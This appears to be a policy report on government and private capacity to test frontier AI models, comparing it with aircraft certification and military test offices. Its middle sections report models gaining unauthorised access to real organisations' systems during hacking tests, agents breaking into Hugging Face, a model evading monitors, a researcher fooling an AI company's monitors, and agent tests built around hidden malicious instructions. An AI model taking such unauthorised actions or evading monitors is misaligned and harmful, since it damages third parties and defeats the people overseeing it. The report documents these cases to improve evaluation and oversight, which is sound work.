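Another approach lets the developer and the evaluator keep their data secret from each other. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, Edwards reported. One established technique uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and both approve the program that combines them. The processor then signs a record of what it ran and releases only the agreed results.

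Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions with automatic scoring. They are much less suitable for elicitation if evaluators can't read the transcripts, because the evaluators can't tell a weak model from a broken test. Evaluators also can't improvise if every change to the program needs the developer's approval. Apart from these limits, a government may be unwilling to trust nuclear design data to an enclave on a company's computer.

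### Government testbeds for other purposes

Government plans also use "testbed" for places where companies and researchers try out AI products. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds for piloting AI in secure, realistic settings, including farming, transport and health care. The EU has funded four similar projects since 2023, for health care, food and farming, manufacturing, and cities. Each has a five-year budget of roughly €40–60 million, or €8–12 million a year. That yearly amount is close to the American testing centre's whole appropriation.

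These facilities can show whether a harvesting robot works in a muddy field. They were not designed to test an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards removed, so their funding shouldn't count as funding for pre-deployment evaluation. The AI Act requires the European Commission to designate testing support structures that can give it technical advice. These structures would be more useful to the AI Office if they had the staff and security to handle such a model.

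### What happened when institutes tested together

The American and British institutes ran separate but complementary tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, covering its abilities in hacking, biology and software development, according to NIST. An international network of AI institutes then tried to get several countries to run the same tests.

In a pilot that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. Technical staff met every week. The members knew that two of the three tests were probably no longer informative, but their aim was to practise working together, according to NIST's copy of the pilot report. In early 2025 Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on whether results change with the language of the test, according to the International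 Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tested AI agents. In one part, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud. In others, a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could accidentally leak private information. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and then human annotators judged it too and could consult the models' verdicts.

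| | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's safe responses | 33–57% | 46% |
| Smaller model's safe responses | 14–35% | 23% |
| First AI judge's disagreement with humans | 15–36% | Not given |
| Second AI judge's disagreement with humans | 23–41% | Not given |

The larger model was safer in English than in other languages, but the smaller one was not. With 156 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The exercise also ran each combination of model and language only once.

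The Farsi results show why institutes need people who can read the transcripts. The smaller model was eight points safer in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canadian annotators concluded that it was worse at carrying out the malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. An institute that imported the English test with its automatic scoring could easily have missed both problems.

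In the other part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They first checked that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as evidence of the office's technical expertise. The exercise at least gave the office, which has few testers, some practice.

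Changing the agent's prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, which is encouraging for institutes that want to reuse each other's results. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also mattered for one model. That model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by 39% when the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. The report's closing advice contradicts its own analysis by attributing this sensitivity to the other model, so an institute that followed the advice would tune the wrong one.

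### One fault reaches everyone

Shared tests also spread mistakes, because every user gets the same faulty tasks until somebody repairs them. In the joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task in the public Intercode set named a file incorrectly, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the simulated machine couldn't reach, and neither model solved it.

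Suppose, for example, that three institutes test a dangerous model, that each has a 10% chance of using a test with a hidden fault that makes it miss the danger, and that faults in separate tests are independent. The table also includes a quick private check by each institute that misses the danger 30% of the time.

| Arrangement | One institute misses the danger | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|
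| Separate tests | 10% | 0.1% |
| One shared test of the same quality | 10% | 10% |
| One shared test that pooled money has improved | 2% | 2% |
| The improved shared test and a private check at each institute | 0.6% | 0.05% |

A better shared test makes each institute more reliable, but all three still fail together 20 times as often as they would with separate tests. Separate tests are therefore better if one credible warning would be enough to start a closer look. Adding even a crude private check works better than either arrangement alone. Real checks would be less independent than assumed here, because evaluators read the same papers and use the same software.

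### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic found a more serious fault in an environment supplied by Irregular. Models in hacking exercises had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that the machines were connected.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened, the earliest in April. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including one of them. Checking the machines' network connections before testing would have been far more effective and much quicker. Anthropic concluded that live monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner. The review covered only Anthropic's own models, and the company urged other developers to look for similar incidents.

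UK AISI reported a separate incident in August, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing accidental connections would not have prevented the incident. A testbed that needs the internet also needs a person or an automated system to stop a run if the model takes unauthorised actions.

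Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It suspended outside tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and its own tests for a shorter time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also paused some higher-risk training. A fault at one contractor thus contributed to stopping cyber tests by every outside organisation evaluating Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic announced on 31 August that outside testing had resumed and launched Mythos 5.1 the next day, so outside evaluators probably had less time than usual for cyber tests of that model.

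Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes made before testing resumed. By default, a cyber test must now run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. Instructions must state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor must end the run if the model goes beyond them. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before the model can carry them out.

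Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another target. In the 2025 joint exercise, faulty tasks made models look less capable than they were. With stronger models, the same kind of fault can endanger people outside the test, so repairing tasks is now also a security measure.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. After investigating further, it blamed both by the end of August. In a later follow-up, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, to test whether a model stays within bounds when doing so means failing.

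The new precautions take time, which is a good argument for sharing a testbed. If ten institutes each maintain an isolated environment, each must test and repair its own, while a shared environment could have a permanent team. Each user should still check its own copy before a run, because the unintended connection was partly the result of a misunderstanding between two organisations.

### Leaks and lost skill

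Each additional institute that uses a private test makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with ten institutes. The institutes could share the software and the method for writing questions but keep separate sets of questions. This would save less money than sharing the questions too, but one leak would not ruin every institute's test.

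Small institutes may also come to depend on the bodies that run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the roles of ten institutes in the network's three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran models in the second and third exercises, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework.

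This is weak evidence that sharing causes institutes to lose skill. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run the models, and Canada can afford to. Annotators also get valuable practice reading transcripts, but they don't learn to set up a model, notice when a simulated machine has failed, or decide when a test needs more attempts. They would need these skills if the lead institute stopped helping.

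Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to models and computing, and lead the work on at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. This would make joint exercises slower and harder to coordinate, but it need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition in African languages. Testing an agent takes more computing, but an institute could start with an open model and a few dozen tasks about fraud in its own country.

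## Testing teams inside laboratories and independent evaluators

An institute that cannot run a model itself usually depends on the developer to run it. Developers have a model long before anyone else, know how they trained it and can repeat a test whenever they like, but they also decide when testing ends.

### Who tests inside a developer, and who can stop a launch

OpenAI organises its tests around its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A Preparedness team runs the tests. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and advises management, which decides whether to launch. A board safety committee can overrule management. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes safety and security as the narrow area where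 the company's nonprofit parent kept total control.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a process in which the company tests successive versions of a model during training, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. A separate Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in colleagues' arguments. In 2025, that team and METR each reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Both saw evidence omitted from the published version, and both accepted the report's assessment of the overall risk level but doubted some of its reasoning. Google DeepMind sends its test results to internal safety councils.

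Everyone who can delay a launch under these policies works for the developer or sits on a board connected to it, so outside evaluators can only try to persuade them.

Testing now has to start earlier, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company began to require an alignment test before its own staff could use Astra-class models, and to restrict their use for a period after the test. It paused work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI revised the card on three dates in the four weeks after publication, and one of the changes corrected scores from a misconfigured health test. Publishing the correction was honest, but the mistake suggests that the testers would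 have benefited from more time before launch.

### How many days outsiders get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Developers seldom publish how long their own teams had with a finished model, so the best evidence on test periods comes from outside evaluators.

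*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research, and many developers disclose nothing, so the list is incomplete. The last row of the table comes from METR's own account.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
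| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

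Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. UK AISI had three working days to evaluate Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Declining was better than reporting no problems without enough evidence.

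Outside evaluators had limited time with models in earlier years too. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. More evaluators now test more models, usually for a week or two. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators often get too little information and access that is too shallow, which extra days would not fix.

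### Closed teams and dismissed researchers

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. None of these teams existed mainly to test models before release, so their closure is weak evidence of lost testing capacity. The company was evidently still willing to pay for such work. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 plus shares, nearly three times the top General Schedule salary.

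The dismissals of October 2026 are more worrying. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so the company lost people who knew what outside investigators need. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will get slower and more guarded answers even where their contracts promise access.

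Security work also competes with testing for staff. OpenAI's new monitors alert staff, who must judge each alarm and can stop a model's work. The people best able to judge these alarms are probably those who would otherwise design and interpret tests. No published data show how many have moved from testing to security.

### What METR can afford and what it may publish

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and has hired steadily since. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This sum is seven times the American centre's annual appropriation, although donors may pay it over several years. It would cover about 200 people for one year, or 50 people for four, at the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a post.

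METR's money comes mainly from donors. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A technical contract with the EU AI Office provides a small part of its income. However, METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates. A developer could withdraw this access, and losing unreleased models would hurt METR more than having to pay for public ones.

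METR's independence has also had legal limits. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block any conclusion that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The best evidence that METR will criticise a developer is its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. A month later, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 cited METR's testing as consistent with the company's own findings on AI research. METR's recent criticism makes this agreement more credible.

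From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR also tried a different kind of assessment, examining the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents could plausibly start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

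METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at launch. This seems right for risks inside a company, and it removes the worst deadline, the model's launch. But a government would not learn from these assessments whether next month's model can help someone make a weapon.

Small evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and they later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with access to several developers' unreleased models will attract better-equipped attackers.

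### Embedded evaluators after September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, which calls only for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

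Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Accenture was a poor choice for showing independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

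The next dispute was over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that as late as 5 October both developers wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

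Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture. METR can also tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In mid-October, it was the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. This requirement is in tension with SecureBio's stated practice of publishing its own report alongside the company's.

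Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people will leave most of the company unexamined. They can still find serious faults, as the single researcher with three weeks did, but a lack of findings about the unexamined parts will not be evidence that those parts are safe.

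OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table is based on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a detailed and fairly critical blog post by thezvi.

| Evaluator | Subject | Staff or length | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
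| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Not stated | Covers one training run; a wider study of monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

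OpenAI cannot remove one of Apollo's findings merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These are good terms for a pilot, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. All three of the dismissed researchers called the announcement a retreat from the promise.

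### Too few auditors for the audits

Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. California has set up a registry of auditors, which should eventually show how many organisations want to do audits. So far, about nine have done or started relevant work with the leading developers: METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio, Redwood Research, Irregular, Gray Swan and Faculty. About six of these have no large commercial ties to a developer.

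For a rough estimate of demand, suppose each of the accord's six signatories hosts either one embedded team of six people or three such teams covering different risks. Suppose also that developers release 30 important models a year and that two evaluation organizations each assign three people to every model for four weeks. A yearly audit takes five people 12 weeks, and a full-time evaluator works 45 weeks a year.

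| Work | One embedded team per developer | Three embedded teams per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation | 36 | 108 |
| Tests before release | 16 | 16 |
| Yearly audits | 8 | 8 |
| Full-time evaluators needed | 60 | 132 |

If the six less conflicted organisations average 25 staff, and half of those staff can carry out an assessment, 75 people are available. That is enough for the smaller programme but far too few for the larger one. The staffing average is a guess, but the supply would have to be nearly twice as large to be enough for the larger programme.

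Governments recruit from the same pool as laboratories and independent evaluators. Before he joined the American institute, Paul Christiano founded the research centre where METR began, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. Adding the 34 posts in the president's 2027 request to the smaller programme would raise demand to 94, already more than the assumed supply.

Some of the work can be done by people who are easier to find. Accountants and security firms can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the records and told its board. Outsiders can also review a developer's methods instead of repeating expensive experiments, as METR and others did for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. But a reviewer who has never elicited a dangerous ability from a model may not notice that the developer stopped trying to elicit one too early.

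### Could private testing replace government testing?

Private evaluators have some advantages. They can pay more than government salary scales allow, and they can start quickly. Amodei made his promise in September, and METR was inside Anthropic by mid-October. Several evaluators can examine the same developer, so one may catch what another misses. A separate government testing body would be hard to justify if private evaluators were also as skilled as government testers, had the same access, were independent of their clients and knew about classified threats.

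Independent evaluators compare fairly well with government bodies on skill. METR probably knows more than any government body about measuring how well AI systems work autonomously, while UK AISI has a stronger public record of breaking safeguards. Neither sector has enough people with these skills.

Private evaluators may now have better access than government ones. METR's staff work inside Anthropic, whereas UK AISI went without early access to some models for about six weeks after the US government intervened. Like private evaluators, the British and American bodies depend on developers' consent, so those governments would lose less legal power than one might expect by moving the work to private firms. But a developer can end a private contract or narrow its scope with little public attention, while shutting out a government has political consequences. The EU AI Office can also fine a developer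 that refuses access.

Independence is the weakest part of the argument. METR is highly independent because donors fund it, but an industry of auditors would probably depend on fees from the companies it audits. Competition can weaken independence further, since a developer can pass over the evaluator that found the most problems and hire a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. A regulator could assign auditors, and a fixed levy could pay for their work, but both measures would require a capable public body.

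Most private evaluators today cannot test for classified threats because they are not allowed to see the relevant information. For example, they cannot judge how close a model's answer comes to secret nuclear design data. Anthropic needed the National Nuclear Security Administration's help to assess nuclear risks in its models. Cleared contractors could do some of this work, but they would draw on the same small supply of cleared specialists as the government. Private testers can take over much of the general work on autonomy, alignment and ordinary cyber risks, but not weapons tests that use classified information.

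### What happened when Boeing certified for the regulator

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator relies on private expertise that it can no longer check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. They stay on the company's payroll but owe a legal duty to the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

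The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. During development, Boeing let MCAS act at low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

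An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Details of the system were scattered across documents, some outdated. The panel thought the agency would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if its technical staff had fully understood what the software did. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, around two dozen of them engineers, while some 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the delegation. The panel questioned whether the office had enough experienced specialists.

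The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report also found conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Some employees who acted for the FAA knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic, but did not tell the agency.

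A committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the FAA's delegation system effective in January 2020 and recommended improving it. Flying had also become much safer during the decades in which the FAA used delegation, and the agency could not realistically employ enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft. The case against the 737 MAX arrangement is therefore the narrower one that the FAA delegated decisions about a system on the aircraft before it understood that system well enough to know which decisions to keep.

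AI testing has one advantage over the certification of Boeing's aircraft, which is that METR's staff are not on Anthropic's payroll. But AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the detailed safety standards that engineers could apply to the aircraft. The American testing centre also cannot stop a launch, whereas Boeing could not sell the aircraft without the FAA's certificate, and the agency grounded the fleet for 20 months.

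In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain safety-critical design decisions until the agency had reviewed the underlying assumptions itself. A similar division of work would suit AI evaluation. Private evaluators could do most of the routine testing, while a government centre kept the classified weapons tests and repeated a random sample of the private work. If three of 30 private evaluations in a year contained a serious mistake, a random sample of six would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three. The centre would also need staff who had run full evaluations recently enough to recognise the mistake.

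## Losing and rebuilding a test organisation, with the record of military test offices

A government centre that leaves most testing to private evaluators can lose its own skills for years before anyone notices. Evaluation capacity can also erode all at once. AI testing bodies are too new to have much of a record of such losses, but the US military has two well-documented cases. Its developmental test organisations shrank in the 1990s, and in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the military's operational test office cut by more than half.

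### Fewer testers or harder work

A testing body has an absolute loss of capacity when it has fewer people, older facilities or less access than before. The loss is relative when its staff, facilities and access stay the same but it has to test more models, or models that take longer to test.

Suppose a centre can complete 12 full evaluations a year and developers release 12 important models. If half the staff leave, the centre can test six of the 12. If nobody leaves, but each evaluation takes a third more work and developers release 18 models, the centre can test nine of the 18. Coverage falls to 50% in both cases, but a staff chart would show only the departures.

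Published reports are also a poor indicator of a test organisation's capacity. A team that has lost half its people can still report on every model by making fewer attempts per result. The faults it misses show up when people are using the model, and somebody then has to trace them back to a weak test.

### The cuts of the 1990s

Weapons go through developmental testing during design, when engineers can still fix faults cheaply. Then, in operational testing, military users try the finished system in realistic conditions. Testers rate the system "effective" if it can do its job and "suitable" if it is reliable and easy enough to maintain in the field.

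Congress ordered cuts to the Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which includes developmental testers, in its defence laws for fiscal 1996 to 1999. The Pentagon also broke up its central office for developmental testing in 1999. In the Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), a task force of advisers to the Pentagon described what happened in each service:

| Service | Developmental test workforce | Government's role in testing |
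|---|---|---|
| Army, 1991–2007 | Soldiers from 1,836 to 61; civilians from 5,610 to 3,076; contractors from 3,072 to 4,599 | Optional for each programme |
| Navy | Down 10% | Still hands-on |
| Air Force, since 1992 | Down about 15%; contractors' share up from 20% to 50% | Increasingly left to the manufacturer |

Total headcounts understate the loss. The Army's test workforce fell by 26%, but the number of soldiers and government civilians in it fell by 58%. The Air Force's own test staff fell by nearly half, according to its figures. The task force thought contractors were useful for extra work but that only permanent civilians could maintain the experience a test organisation needs. The Air Force also went from writing about 200 developmental test reports a year in the 1980s to about 50 a year from the mid-1990s. Some test organisations replaced written reports with quick briefings that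 nobody archived.

About half of the programmes that completed their first operational tests after 2000 fell short on effectiveness, suitability or both, mostly because of poor reliability. In *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, DiPetto (2008) put the share of unsuitable systems as high as 80% for some types of equipment.

### Did the loss of testers cause the failures?

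The task force did not put most of the blame on testing, although the timing fits. It concluded that no amount of testing could rescue a programme that had planned badly for reliability. In the 1980s, engineers had practised "reliability growth", testing a system from the start of development, fixing whatever broke and testing again. Programmes that did this between 1980 and 1988 quadrupled the average time between failures, but most programmes dropped the practice in the mid to late 1990s. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reached a similar view in 2007, blaming vague reliability requirements and contracts that did not address reliability. These problems often arose long before operational testing began.

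Weapons had also become more complex, with more software and more links to other systems. Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept reliability growth testing, but many of them still had high failure rates, so the end of that practice can't fully explain the failures. Complexity may explain some of the rest, along with the weak initial requirements that the task force found.

Rushed schedules explain more. After the attacks of September 2001, the Army ran some tests up to 24 hours a day, six days a week, and cut back on trials in cold and tropical conditions. Developmental testers often found reliability faults that programmes had no time or money to fix. The officials who certified weapons as ready for operational testing usually knew about the major shortcomings but rarely delayed the tests. More testers would have made little difference in those cases, because nobody acted on what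 the existing ones had found.

The Navy is the closest to a comparison group, since it cut only 10% of its testers and kept the rest in hands-on work. In 264 operational tests between fiscal 1999 and May 2007, an average of 86% of its systems were effective and 67% were suitable. Between 33% and 47% therefore failed on at least one measure, depending on how many failed on both, compared with about half across the Pentagon. If cutting testers had been the main cause of the failures, the Navy should have done much better.

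The comparison is rough because the Navy counted test events, not programmes, and its testers may have been lenient. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) describes a case in which Navy testers found the EA-18G, an electronic warfare aircraft, suitable but DOT&E did not.

The best evidence that staff cuts did harm concerns a small group, the reliability engineers, who wrote reliability requirements for contracts as well as checking the results. One weapons-buying centre had 50 of them in 1997 and five in 2007. At another centre, a major programme's first contract had no suitability requirements, and the software crashed so often in operational testing that the testers stopped. The cuts therefore probably contributed to the failures, more because officials lacked knowledgeable people when they planned the programmes than because tests were missed.

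### The repair of 2009

In May 2009 Congress passed the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act, which created director positions for developmental testing and for systems engineering, the work of turning military needs into a workable design. The Pentagon set up both offices within a month, but the developmental test director did not arrive for another nine months, more than ten years after the old office closed. GAO found that both directors were still looking for money, staff and office space in July 2010.

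In fiscal 2009 the new test office approved 25 test plans and reviewed testing on 17 programmes. The two offices hoped to eventually monitor about 200 programmes. The test office's first assessments had no standard format, partly because it was still acquiring the expertise to make them.

Its sister office had some early successes. It found risks in the EA-18G's software and mission planning, and the programme delayed operational testing by six weeks to deal with them. It also warned that Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, would very probably fail operational testing, but nobody funded the reliability improvements.

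The Pentagon did not track how many of the directors' recommendations programmes adopted, so GAO could not tell whether the law was working. The problems continued, and GAO's *Weapons Acquisition Reform* (2011) called for further action on developmental testing. The fiscal 2012 budget cut nearly $1.2 billion, or 17%, from the developmental test ranges' planned funding through 2015, according to GAO slides archived by NDIA, a defence industry association. The services did not know how the cut would affect weapons programmes. GAO still said in a later review that developmental testing needed dedicated leaders and staff.

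### The operational test office in May 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's jamming, to judge independently whether new weapons work. It reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. The military services run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans and assesses the results.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and keep only 30 civilians and 15 military staff. According to DefenseScoop, he wrote that an internal study had recommended this size. He argued that the office's extra work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

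The size of the cut depends on whom one counts:

| Who is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with somebody in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff, according to a defence official | 94 | 45 or 46 | About half |

The 106 figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). These counts exclude the 100 to 200 contract staff whom Hegseth also ordered the office to drop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025).

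Salaries can't account for all of the promised $300 million in savings. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a post, 96 civilian posts would cost about $34 million. Two hundred contractors at an assumed $500,000 each would add $100 million. More than half of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, probably from research, data and equipment that the office had paid for.

### What the office covered afterwards

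Some of the posts soon came back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers for most of the office's civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An average for the whole office would hide the difference between cyber, which had nearly recovered by January, and land warfare, which had about a quarter of its earlier posts.

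The number of weapons programmes that DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. That happens every year, however, and the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from 2.1 before the staff cut to 5.8 just after it. It then fell to 3.8 once the office had 45 posts, assuming that the list stayed at 173.

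Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, kept DOT&E's central store of test data, and when the cut stopped its work, staff had trouble reaching the data for about two months. GAO also found that the office had lost secure rooms, which made classified work harder.

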